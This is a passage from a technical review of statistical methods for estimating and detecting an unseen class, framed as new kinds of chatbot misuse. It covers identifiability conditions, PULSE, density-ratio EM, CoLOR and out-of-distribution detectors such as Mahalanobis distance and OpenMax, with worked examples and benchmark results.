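Separability requires that the unseen class not overlap with the known classes. The known classes can overlap with each other, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose fraud cases are 70% text and 30% images, malware cases are 20% text and 80% images, and unseen cases are all audio. A batch with 27% text, 33% images and 40% audio must then be 30% fraud, 30% malware and 40% unseen.

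In this example, strong positivity fails because neither known class has an input that belongs only to it. The analyst has to solve for the two known shares together, because taking the smallest ratio for each class separately would give 39% fraud and 41% malware, leaving only 20% for the unseen class. In the bank-transfer example, separability fails because the unseen class can overlap with fraud and malware, so neither condition implies the other.

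Neither strong positivity nor separability is necessary to recover the unseen share. Garg and colleagues give an example with four inputs, where both known classes occur at all four and the unseen class occurs at two. Both conditions fail, but only one split satisfies weak positivity, so weak positivity is enough here to recover the unseen share of 40%.

### When the unseen class doesn't contain the known one

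Irreducibility, a weaker assumption than having a free region, means that the unseen class's distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the known class. Split B violates it because 300 of its 700 unseen cases follow the harmless pattern exactly. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, as long as the batch differs from the known class, exactly one split satisfies irreducibility, and it is the one with the smallest unseen share. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes this as choosing the split that makes the two components as different as possible.

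With one known class, if the classes don't overlap at all, there is a free region, and a free region implies irreducibility. If there are finitely many possible inputs, irreducibility also implies a free region. On a continuous scale, however, irreducibility can hold even when the classes overlap everywhere, because the ratio of the unseen density to the known density only has to approach zero. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) gives the example of two Gaussians with different means, where the known class has a variance at least as large as that of the unseen class. If the known class is N(0,1) and the unseen class is N(3,1), both can produce a case at any point, but far enough to the left, nearly every case comes from the known class.

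Sanderson and Scott extend the idea to several known classes. A known class's share is recoverable if no mixture of the other classes, including the unseen one, contains that class. The smallest ratio then gives each known class's share, and the unseen class's share is the remainder.

Irreducibility is sufficient but not necessary. If it fails and the analyst has no other information, the smallest ratio underestimates the unseen share. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give a formula for this error, which for one known class is equivalent to

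$$\text{estimated unseen share}=(1-c)\times\text{true unseen share}$$

where $c$ is the largest fraction of the unseen distribution that the known class could account for. If split B is the truth, $c$ is 3/7, and the estimate is 40% instead of 70%. In the Gaussian example, raising the unseen class's standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes $c$ about 0.11, so a true share of 40% comes out as 35.5%. The proportional error doesn't depend on how common the class is, so a share of 0.1% would come out as 0.089%. That would hardly matter in practice, but a new kind of misuse that often looks just like harmless chat could have a much larger $c$.

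Zhu and colleagues expect irreducibility to fail in some real cases, such as the search for radioactive material. There, the known class is the spectrum of a source such as caesium-137, and the unseen class is background radiation, which usually covers all the source's energies and varies from place to place.

They show that outside knowledge about a single region can be enough. If reviewers read a random sample of the conversations without photographs and found that half were harmless, the harmless share would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, as in split B. Knowing only that at most 70% of them were harmless would also help, because such a limit can reduce the error and never increases it. But for a class that makes up 0.1% of traffic, reviewers might have to distinguish a region that is 100% harmless from one that is 99.95% harmless, which would require reading thousands of conversations.

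### A floor without a ceiling

Even if irreducibility fails, the smallest ratio gives a valid lower bound on the unseen share. Blanchard and colleagues derive a similar bound from any detector. If a detector flags a fraction $r$ of the batch and has a false positive rate of $a$ on known cases, then

$$\pi_{K+1}\ge\frac{r-a}{1-a}$$

because even if it caught every new case, false alarms could not account for the rest of what it flagged. The detector in the introduction flagged 1,059 of 100,000 conversations and had a false positive rate of 1%. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.06%, when the true share was 0.1%.

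With real data, the bound also has to allow for chance. If there were no new abuse, the detector would flag about 1,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of about 31, so an excess of 59 is not quite two standard deviations. The analyst would also need to know the false positive rate very precisely, because a rate of 1.06% would explain the whole excess.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on the new class's share holds for every distribution, unless there are finitely many inputs. Whatever the sample size, the new class could resemble the known one too closely for the sample to reveal it. A batch can therefore provide strong evidence that new cases are present, but never strong evidence that they are absent.

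### Restricting the shape of the unseen class

AMDA, the Gaussian model from the previous section, needs none of these conditions on overlap. Suppose the batch is 60% N(0,1), which is the known class, and 40% N(3,1). If the known share were 30%, the unseen class would need one hump at 0 and another at 3. A single Gaussian can't have two humps, so if the unseen class must be a single Gaussian, only the 60:40 split is possible. But if the model had two new Gaussians, one could match the known class exactly, and the split would again be ambiguous. An information criterion would usually remove the extra component.

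The density ratio model restricts the shape less. It leaves the density of one known class, say $f_1$, completely free, but assumes that the log ratio of any two class densities is linear in chosen features $\phi(x)$:

$$\log\frac{f_k(x)}{f_1(x)}=\alpha_k+\beta_k^{\top}\phi(x),\qquad k=2,\dots,K+1$$

Gaussians with the same covariance matrix fit this model when the features are just the measurements. If the covariances differ, the features also need to include the squares and products of the measurements.

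Suppose the number of photographs is the only feature in the photograph example. Under the density ratio model, each additional photograph must multiply the ratio of the unseen density to the harmless density by the same factor. Only one split of the batch satisfies this, with a third of the conversations harmless and two thirds unseen, and the unseen ones in the pattern 20:30:50. Dividing this by the harmless pattern of 50:30:20 gives 0.4, 1 and 2.5, each 2.5 times the one before. The batch therefore contains about 667 unseen cases under this model, but 400 if we instead assume that some region is free of them. Both splits match the batch exactly, so we can't tell from the batch which assumption is correct.

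Liu and colleagues prove that the model identifies all the shares under mild conditions: the unseen class is present, the classes have different coefficients $\beta_k$ and no feature is redundant. There is at least one exception that these conditions don't rule out. If the only feature is whether a conversation has any photographs, every possible distribution fits the model, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The share is then ambiguous again. This shouldn't be a problem with embeddings, whose values vary continuously.

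Under the density ratio model, the unseen class occurs everywhere the known classes do, because an exponential is never zero. Weak positivity therefore fails, but the share is still identifiable. This is consistent with the proof that weak positivity is necessary, because that proof assumes no restriction on the unseen class's distribution. Relabelling some unseen cases as known still gives another split of the batch, but the unseen class in that split no longer fits the density ratio model.

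The recovered share is then only as accurate as the model. Sang, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* that the linear form can be badly wrong when the true relationship is curved. With one known class, they let each feature have its own curved effect and show that the share remains identifiable. This flexibility has a limit, because a model that could fit any unseen class would fit both split A and split B.

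### Known classes must look the same in use

All these results for open-set label shift assume that each known class has the same distribution in training and in use. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on unseen classes essentially relied on this invariance assumption without stating it.

PU learning usually assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the known class. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random" and explain why it often fails. For example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how severe their symptoms are and on their social and economic position, so diagnosed patients don't represent everyone with the disease.

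As with AMDA's frozen components, a change in a known class can look like a new class. Suppose there are no stalking requests, but people have started attaching more photographs to harmless chats, which changes the pattern of those chats from 50:30:20 to 40:30:30. The smallest ratio of new to old is 40/50, or 0.8, so the method estimates that 20% of the batch is unseen. It gives this nonexistent class a pattern of 0:30:70, the same as the stalking requests in split A.

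Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that strong positivity is no longer sufficient once the known classes can change. Their counterexample has four possible inputs. During training, one known class occurs mostly at input 1 and the other mostly at input 2, but each has a few cases at input 3 or 4. In use, half of the batch is at input 3 and half at input 4. The known cases may all have moved to input 3, with the new class at input 4, or the reverse. The training data and the batch are the same in both situations, so a classifier that is right about every case in one would be wrong about every case in the other. Strong positivity doesn't help, even though the unseen class is absent from inputs 1 and 2 in both situations.

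Separability can survive such changes. If the unseen class never occurs where the training data do, and the known classes stay within the range the training data cover, then everything outside that range belongs to the unseen class, however the known classes have shifted within it. Chaudhari and colleagues build their method on these two requirements. For misuse, the requirements would mean that a new kind of abuse never resembles any conversation in the training data, and that every harmless conversation resembles at least one of them.

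*Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) models the change when there is a single known class. It uses one log-linear relationship for how the known class has changed since the labelled sample and another for how the unseen class differs from it. The share of the unseen class is still identifiable under some further mild assumptions. The paper also provides a test of whether the known class has changed, but the test depends on both relationships having the right form.

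## How do recent estimators work, and how accurate are they?

Strong positivity and the density ratio model each lead to a practical estimator. Garg and colleagues designed PULSE, which relies on strong positivity. Under this assumption, a known class's share of the batch equals the smallest ratio of the batch's density to that class's density. Density estimates are unreliable in hundreds of dimensions, so PULSE uses a classifier's scores, which have only one dimension per class.

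Say that a classifier gives 50% of labelled fraud cases a fraud score above 0.95, and that 10% of the batch scores as high. If nearly all of those batch cases are fraud, fraud makes up 10/50, or 20%, of the batch. A higher threshold would let in fewer cases from other classes, but it would also leave fewer cases to count. Best bin estimation, the technique PULSE uses, picks the threshold $c$ that minimises

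$$\frac{q(c)}{q_k(c)}+\frac{1+\gamma}{q_k(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_k}}\right)$$

Here $q(c)$ is the fraction of the batch's $m$ cases that score above $c$, and $q_k(c)$ is the same fraction for the $n_k$ labelled cases of class $k$. The first term is the estimated share, and the second is an allowance for chance, with $\delta$ set to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.01. With 1,000 labelled fraud cases and a batch of 10,000, the allowance is 0.11 if half of the labelled cases score above the threshold, but 0.57 if only a tenth do.

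An analyst could estimate every known share this way and assign the remainder to the unseen class. Garg and colleagues call this k-PU, because it solves a separate PU problem for each known class. Each estimate tends to be too high, and the errors add up. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, they used 85 known classes, and the errors in the known shares added up to 631 percentage points. That left nothing for the unseen class, which made up 30% of the batch. On four of their seven datasets, k-PU estimated the unseen share as zero.

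### One PU problem instead of many

PULSE uses the known classes' estimated shares only to work out their proportions relative to each other. Take a batch that is really 30% fraud, 10% malware and 60% unseen:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and use best bin estimation to get each known share. Suppose this gives 36% for fraud and 12% for malware.
2. Rescale these so that they add up to 100%, which gives 75% and 25%. Both estimates were a fifth too high, so the error cancels. It wouldn't cancel if only one of them were too high.
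3. Resample the labelled data in the ratio 75:25, to match the known part of the batch.
4. Treat the resampled data as a single known class and solve one PU problem. This gives the unseen share and a second classifier, which separates known cases from unseen ones.
5. Combine the two classifiers. If the second gives a case an 80% probability of being known, and the first, adjusted to the new proportions, splits that 90:10 between fraud and malware, the result is 72% fraud, 8% malware and 20% unseen.

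Step 4 can fail because a large neural network can memorise which cases came from the batch and then classify all of them as unseen. To prevent this, PULSE alternates between estimating the share of the batch that belongs to known classes and retraining the second classifier. If the estimate is 40%, it drops the 40% of batch cases that look most like the labelled data and trains the classifier on the rest as provisional examples of the unseen class. This resembles EM, except that each case is either kept or dropped instead of being given fractional membership.

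Garg and colleagues prove that if every known class has a score threshold that only its own cases exceed, the total error in the known shares in step 1 shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{K^3/n}+\sqrt{K^2/m}$, where $K$ is the number of known classes, $n$ is the number of labelled cases and $m$ is the number of cases in the batch. If the number of known classes doubles, keeping this bound constant takes about eight times as many labelled cases and a batch four times as large. If no such threshold exists, the shares stay biased no matter how much data there is.

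### Seven rearranged datasets

To test PULSE, Garg and colleagues took seven labelled datasets and combined some of the classes in each into a single unseen class. They split each remaining class at random between the training data and the batch, in varying proportions, and hid the batch's labels. The datasets are semi-synthetic because the cases are real, but the random split gives the known classes the same distribution in the training data and the batch. The table gives percentage accuracy over all classes.

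| Dataset | Unseen share | PULSE | k-PU | Best open-set domain adaptation method | PULSE's error in the unseen share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 22% | 86.1 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 30% | 63.4 | 36.3 | 47.3 | 7.8 points |
| Entity30 (images) | 39% | 58.0 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 5.4 points |
| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 37% | 62.2 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 6.1 points |
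| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 64% | 87.8 | 85.9 | 76.5 | 5.8 points |
| BreakHis (breast tumours) | 27% | 79.1 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 5.4 points |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 31% | 48.9 | 46.0 | 43.8 | 4.3 points |

Open-set domain adaptation methods allow the known classes to change in both appearance and proportion, and they mostly rely on heuristics. Garg and colleagues describe PULSE's accuracy gain over these methods as 10 to 25%. In the table, PULSE's lead over the best of them ranges from 5 percentage points on DermNet to 19 on Newsgroups-20. The gap between PULSE and k-PU is below 4 points on four of the seven datasets.

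The rival methods also ran with their default settings, and several flag a case as unseen when their uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, using the best threshold raised the leading rival from 70.4% to 75.6%. An analyst wouldn't have the labels needed to find that threshold, so the default is arguably the fairer comparison. Still, part of PULSE's lead comes from default thresholds that didn't suit the data.

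Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well the methods identify the unseen class. PULSE's recall for that class was 88% on CIFAR-10, but only 64% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on DermNet. On CIFAR-100, k-PU's recall was 99%, but it classified only 23% of the known cases correctly. It also estimated the unseen share of that dataset at zero. These results can conflict because k-PU estimates shares and classifies cases separately, without a step that makes them consistent.

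Better embeddings made PULSE much more accurate on one dataset, Entity30. Starting the network from features learned from unlabelled images raised PULSE's accuracy from 58.0% to 72.4% and reduced its error in the unseen share from 5.4 points to 0.2. However, those features were learned from ImageNet, a large image collection that includes Entity30, so the network had probably already been trained on images from the "unseen" classes, though without their labels.

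### EM for the density ratio model

Liu and colleagues' estimator uses the density ratio model, in which the density of class $k$ is the density of class 1 times $r_k(x)=\exp\{\alpha_k+\beta_k^{\top}\phi(x)\}$, with $r_1(x)=1$. It doesn't need a region where only one class occurs.

Empirical likelihood does not assume a shape for the baseline density $f_1$. It places a probability $p_i$ on each of the $N$ observed cases, labelled or not, and treats these as the whole baseline distribution. Under class $k$, case $i$ has probability $p_i r_k(x_i)$. For each class, these probabilities must add up to one over the $N$ cases.

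In the photograph example, multiplying the harmless pattern of 50:30:20 by the factors 0.4, 1 and 2.5 gives the unseen class's pattern of 20:30:50, which also adds up to 100. Each class is a reweighting of the same observed cases.

The log-likelihood has three parts:

$$\ell=\sum_{\text{all } i}\log p_i+\sum_{\text{labelled } i}\log r_{y_i}(x_i)+\sum_{\text{batch } j}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\pi_k r_k(x_j)$$

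The first two parts together are the log-probability of the labelled cases under their own classes, plus the baseline probabilities of the batch cases. The third part brings in the mixture, because the batch cases have no labels $y$. EM maximises the whole expression. Its E-step computes the responsibility of class $k$ for batch case $j$:

$$w_{jk}=\frac{\pi_k r_k(x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1}\pi_l r_l(x_j)}$$

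The baseline density appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The algorithm can therefore calculate how likely a case is to be new without estimating a density in many dimensions.

The M-step is a multinomial logistic regression, a standard model for predicting one of several classes from features. Each labelled case enters the regression once, under its own label. Each batch case enters $K+1$ times, once under every class, with its responsibilities as weights. Ordinary statistical software can fit this. The slopes are the new $\beta_k$, but the intercepts $\alpha_k^*$ also depend on how many cases of each class the combined data contain, which calls for a correction:

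$$\alpha_k=\alpha_k^*-\log\frac{N_k}{N_1},\qquad N_k=n_k+\sum_j w_{jk},\qquad \pi_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j w_{jk}$$

For the unseen class, $n_{K+1}$ is zero. The new share $\pi_k$ is an average over the batch alone, so a large labelled dataset can't dilute the unseen class as it can in the transductive version of AMDA. The M-step also updates each $p_i$, in proportion to the regression's probability that case $i$ belongs to class 1.

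In the photograph data, the 1,000 labelled harmless chats split 500, 300 and 200 by number of photographs, and the batch splits 300, 300 and 400. The algorithm starts with an unseen share of 50% and a ratio that doubles with each extra photograph. In the first round, the E-step gives the unseen class responsibilities of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.68, which average 0.53 over the batch, so the share rises to 53%. The regression raises the factor per photograph from 2 to about 2.4. Further rounds approach the solution from the previous section, a share of 67% and a factor of 2.5.

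Liu and colleagues recommend the usual practice of running EM from several starting points. If the features are an embedding of 300 numbers, the unseen class needs 302 parameters (301 coefficients and a share), far fewer than an unrestricted Gaussian. That is still a lot for a class with a hundred members, and Liu and colleagues leave to future work a version for high dimensions that penalises large coefficients. The model also has only one unseen class, so two unrelated new kinds of abuse would have to use the same coefficients, which may fit neither.

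### Intervals and unequal costs

PULSE gives a single number for each share. Liu and colleagues also give a confidence interval, which they believe is the first valid one for open-set label shift. To test a trial value for a share, they fix the share there, refit everything else and see how far the likelihood falls:

$$R(\pi_k)=2\{\ell(\text{best fit})-\ell(\text{best fit with the share fixed at }\pi_k)\}$$

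If the trial value is the true one and the sample is large, $R$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore contains every trial value for which $R$ is at most 3.84.

The fitted model also gives each case a posterior probability for every class, and the classifier can take into account that some mistakes are worse than others. If $q(k,j)$ is the cost of giving label $j$ to a case from class $k$, the best label is the one with the lowest expected cost:

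$$\arg\min_j\sum_{k\ne j}q(k,j)\,P(Y=k\mid x)$$

If a conversation has a 92% posterior probability of being harmless and an 8% probability of belonging to the unseen class, a classifier that weights all errors equally labels it harmless. If missing new abuse is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 for calling the conversation harmless and 0.92 for flagging it, so the classifier flags it. Liu and colleagues weighted all errors equally in every experiment, which is a poor fit for rare and serious misuse.

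### Simulated cases and phone prices

Their simulation has three known classes and one unseen class. Each case has six normally distributed measurements, and only the means differ between classes. The unseen class's mean is 1.7 standard deviations from the means of two known classes, so it overlaps heavily with both. Each of the 1,000 repetitions has 1,200 labelled cases and a batch of 1,200 unlabelled cases, 40% of which belong to the unseen class.

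With equal numbers of labelled cases per class, the average estimate of the unseen share was within 1% of the truth for the density ratio method and 6% too high for PULSE. The typical (root mean square) errors were 0.040 and 0.101. Most of PULSE's error came from estimates that varied widely from one sample to the next. The bias that Liu and colleagues stress was only 0.024. The density ratio method's 95% intervals contained the true share in 93.3% to 95.1% of repetitions, depending on the class and on the mix of the labelled data. Its classification accuracy was 0.715, about 7% better than PULSE, though the classes overlap so much that no method could classify these cases very accurately.

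The simulation uses normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, which always satisfy the density ratio model. Normal distributions also overlap everywhere, which violates strong positivity, so the simulation meets the assumption of only one of the two methods it compares.

*Navigating challenges in classification and outlier detection*, an earlier talk on the same model by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), includes a simulation that breaks the assumption by giving the classes different correlations between measurements. The average error in the shares stayed within 0.004, but the class means were at least 2.8 standard deviations apart, which made the shares easier to estimate than in the 2025 simulation. A wrong model matters more when the classes overlap heavily, because the estimate then depends more on the assumed shape of the classes.

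For real data, Liu and colleagues used 2,000 mobile phones in four price bands, with 20 features for each phone, such as weight and memory size. They treated the most expensive band as unseen. The labelled data consisted of 250 phones from each of the three cheaper bands, and the batch contained the other 750 phones from those bands plus all 500 expensive ones.

| Price band | True share | Density ratio estimate (95% interval) | PULSE |
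|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.207 (0.185 to 0.230) | 0.112 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.188 (0.166 to 0.210) | 0.133 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.191 (0.170 to 0.214) | 0.368 |
| Very high (unseen) | 0.40 | 0.414 (0.387 to 0.442) | 0.388 |

Over 100 random splits, the density ratio method averaged 0.945 accuracy on held-out phones, and PULSE averaged 0.789. Yet PULSE estimated the unseen share just as well, with an error of 0.012 against 0.014 for the density ratio method. It did worse on the known bands, giving the third nearly twice its true share. Much of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from confusing known bands with each other, which would matter less to someone looking only for new cases. The unseen band is also at one end of an ordered scale, which probably suits a log-linear model.

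The talk also reports results on four more real datasets, which are less consistent. On three of them, the estimated unseen share was within 0.03 of the true share. On the fourth, a dataset of forest trees with cottonwood willow as the unseen class, the estimate was 0.106 and the true share was 0.196. The method can therefore underestimate an unseen class's share by nearly half, even when the class makes up about a fifth of the batch.

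An accurate estimate of the unseen class's share also doesn't guarantee that the method can identify which cases belong to that class. One of the datasets records people walking, sitting and standing, with standing as the unseen class. Liu and colleagues estimated its share as 0.488, close to the true 0.501. But when they set the detector to wrongly flag about 5% of each known class, it flagged only about 25% of the standing cases, presumably because sitting and standing produce similar measurements.

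### Smaller classes and changing backgrounds

The unseen share is at least 22% in all seven main PULSE datasets. Chaudhari and colleagues later compared PULSE with their own method, CoLOR, at a lower share, about 7% of the batch on average. They used photographs in which the known classes were indoor scenes and the unseen class was an outdoor scene.

CoLOR trains several detectors at once, each of which must flag a different fraction of the batch and as few of the labelled cases as possible. It then keeps the detector that flags the largest share of the batch while flagging less than 1% of held-out labelled cases. This choice makes sense if the unseen class is separable from everything in the training data, as CoLOR assumes.

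The comparison used two measures of how well each method ranks cases by novelty. AUROC is the probability that a random unseen case ranks above a random known one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is roughly the fraction of flagged cases that are unseen, averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing would give about 0.07 here.

| Method | AUROC, known classes unchanged | AUROC, known classes changed | Average precision, unchanged | Average precision, changed |
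|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Classifier separating training data from batch | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The "unchanged" columns show the setting PULSE was built for, but surprisingly, a plain classifier that separates the training data from the batch ranked the cases perfectly there and PULSE did not. In Garg and colleagues' tests, PULSE had been more accurate than that kind of classifier on all seven datasets. Chaudhari and colleagues ran PULSE as a rival to their own method, so this may not be the best it can do, but the result does suggest that its lead depends on the dataset and perhaps on the unseen share. They also found that existing methods become much worse at detecting an unseen class as it gets smaller.

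Scene photographs were easy for CoLOR. On Amazon product reviews, where the unseen class was a new product category and the mix of positive and negative reviews had changed, its average precision was 0.54, compared with 0.21 for PULSE. Reviews resemble chatbot conversations much more than photographs do, so the review result is probably the better guide to how well CoLOR would work on conversations.

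### Is there an unseen class at all?

An investigator can't use Liu and colleagues' intervals to determine whether a batch contains anything new, because the theory behind them assumes that the unseen share is above zero.

One difficulty is that a share can't be negative. If the true share is zero, any error in the estimate is upwards, so a batch with nothing new in it can easily produce a small positive share. A more serious difficulty is that when $\pi_{K+1}$ is zero, the unseen class's coefficients $\alpha_{K+1}$ and $\beta_{K+1}$ have no effect on the likelihood, so no amount of data could show which values are right. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) points out that an extra component can also be superfluous because it has the same parameters as an existing one. In that case its share could take many values without changing the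 fit.

In ordinary problems, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding unnecessary parameters follows a chi-square distribution, so the analyst knows how large a gain to expect by chance. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of cases in which the standard theory fails, explains that this doesn't hold for mixtures, because some parameters disappear from the model when the extra component is absent. EM searches through many possible unseen classes and keeps the best, so the gain is the largest of many chance gains. With 20 independent places to look, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

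The theory can fail even if the analyst knows exactly what the unseen class would look like. Suppose the known class is N(0,1) and the unseen class would be N(0,4). Far from zero, the unseen density is much larger than the known one, so a single extreme case can dominate the result. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter, is infinite when the unseen class's share is zero. *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models* (2024) shows that the usual normal approximations are wrong in such cases. For the normal mixtures in *Estimating the Number of Components*, the information is finite only if the largest variance allowed is less than twice the largest variance among the true components. That paper describes such a limit as hard to justify in practice and tests for duplicate components instead.

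Simulation can replace the missing chi-square result. *Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait* (2018), a genetics paper, fits the model without the extra component, generates many artificial datasets from it, and then fits models with and without the component to each. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets in which adding the component produces at least as large a gain as it does in the real data. The paper also describes a version that shuffles the real data, which is the preferred version for its own test. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) describes large-sample results from 2002 and 2009 that make it possible to derive critical values for the likelihood ratio.

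To test for an unseen class by simulation, an analyst could draw artificial batches from held-out labelled cases, using the class shares that best fit the real batch without an unseen class. If adding an unseen class improved the fit at least as much in 10 of 1,000 artificial batches as in the real one, the p-value would be 1%. With 20 starting points per batch, fitting just the model with an unseen class would take 20,000 runs of EM. A low p-value might only mean that the known classes have changed, because the artificial batches don't reflect such changes.

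Even a perfectly calibrated test will miss a class that is too rare and too similar to the known ones. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) sets out the limit for a simple case, in which $n$ measurements come from N(0,1) except for a fraction $\epsilon=n^{-\beta}$ that come from N($\mu$,1), with $\mu=\sqrt{2r\log n}$. For rare classes, with $\beta$ between ½ and 1, the boundary is

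$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt](1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is below this boundary, then as $n$ grows, no test can do better than raising alarms at random. Above it, a test can succeed almost every time, even without knowing the share or the shift in advance. With 100,000 cases in total, the boundary is a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations if 100 are new and about 2.7 if 10 are new. These figures are only rough guides, because the result is for very large samples and assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the known class exactly.

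Near the boundary, a test might show that new cases exist without identifying them. If 100 of 100,000 cases were new and their mean were shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations, even a case four standard deviations above the known mean would have only about a 12% chance of being new.

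## What can be done without modelling the unseen class?

The estimators described so far need a batch of unlabelled cases that already contains the new class. A company that wants to judge each conversation as it arrives has no such batch. Several other methods need only data about the known classes, because they measure how poorly a case fits those classes.

The simplest method, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, flags a case when the classifier's confidence, measured by its largest softmax probability, falls below a threshold. That probability can be very misleading on its own. Their network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But it was usually more confident about real digits, so the AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 0.90.

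They also trained text classifiers on some subjects and held out others. The AUROC was 0.95 with 12 of 52 Reuters subjects held out, but only 0.75 with five of 20 newsgroups. A grammar tagger trained on newspaper text scored only 0.61 at picking out words from blogs, which are written in a style similar to the newspaper's.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a confidence threshold measures doubt about which known label is right, but the analyst wants to know whether any of them is right. They note that the threshold still performs about as well as any newer method on standard benchmarks.

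### Distance to the known classes

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the mean of a class, relative to how widely the known classes spread in that direction:

$$D_k^2(x)=(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes the usual detector, which estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the known classes. The detector flags a case if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean exceeds a threshold. In effect, this keeps AMDA's frozen Gaussians, but with a shared covariance matrix, and replaces the new component for the unseen class with the threshold.

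Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with fraud centred on (0, 0) and malware on (10, 0). Both classes are Gaussian and equally common, with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Here are three cases:

| Case | Squared distance to fraud | Squared distance to malware | Fraud cases at least as far out | Posterior for fraud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 12.25 | 32% | 99.3% |
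| (5, 0) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 4% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 41 | 0.03% | over 99.99% |

Although the case at (0, 2) is the closest of the three to the fraud mean in ordinary distance, it is by far the strangest, because fraud hardly varies in the vertical direction. A confidence threshold would accept this case and flag the one at (5, 0), which is only ambiguous.

The percentages in the fourth column depend on the classes being Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of real embeddings vary much more within and between classes than they would if the classes were Gaussian, which makes the detector worse, so they first scale every embedding to the same length. *MahaVar* (2026) instead adds a measure of how much a case's distances to the different classes vary.

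Neither change helps if the embedding doesn't capture the difference between the known and unseen classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to look for dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

An embedding can also contain irrelevant dimensions that make unseen data harder to detect. In tests on four larger image networks, Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the known data from one unseen dataset, and AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unseen data, and directions that suited one unseen dataset could make others harder to detect. An embedding from a general-purpose language model would probably preserve more distinctions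 than one from a classifier trained on three kinds of misuse, but it would also have more irrelevant dimensions. Results on language-model failures are a better guide than these image tests to which effect is larger.

The standard approach to open-set recognition is still to set a threshold on an input's similarity to the nearest known class, according to Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*. They warn that a damaged example of a known class can also be far from every known class, and the system will then reject it with high confidence.

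### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, an early attempt to give neural networks an "unknown" output. For each known class, OpenMax averages the network's final scores, before softmax, over the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures the distance from each of those images' scores to the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.

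For a new image, OpenMax uses the fitted distribution to judge how extreme the image's distance is from each of the top-scoring classes. The more extreme the distance, the more of that class's score it moves to an extra "unknown" class. It then applies softmax to the new scores. Suppose a conversation scores 10 for fraud, 3 for harmless and 1 for malware, so softmax gives fraud a probability of 99.9%. If the conversation is so far from typical fraud that OpenMax moves 80% of the fraud score, fraud keeps 2, "unknown" gets 8, and the probability of "unknown" becomes 99%.

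Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks label confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold, about 4.3% of the total. OpenMax is particularly good at rejecting fooling images, which made up half of the unfamiliar images, so the gain on real unseen classes may be smaller.

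Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably miss an unseen class that is a close variant of a known one, such as another species of shark. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that OpenMax works well on unknowns that are very different from the known classes but loses its advantage on those that resemble them. Geng and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose how many distances to include in the Weibull fit. The probability of "unknown" also contains no information about how common unseen classes are, so averaging it over a batch would not estimate their share of the batch.

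### Conformal p-values

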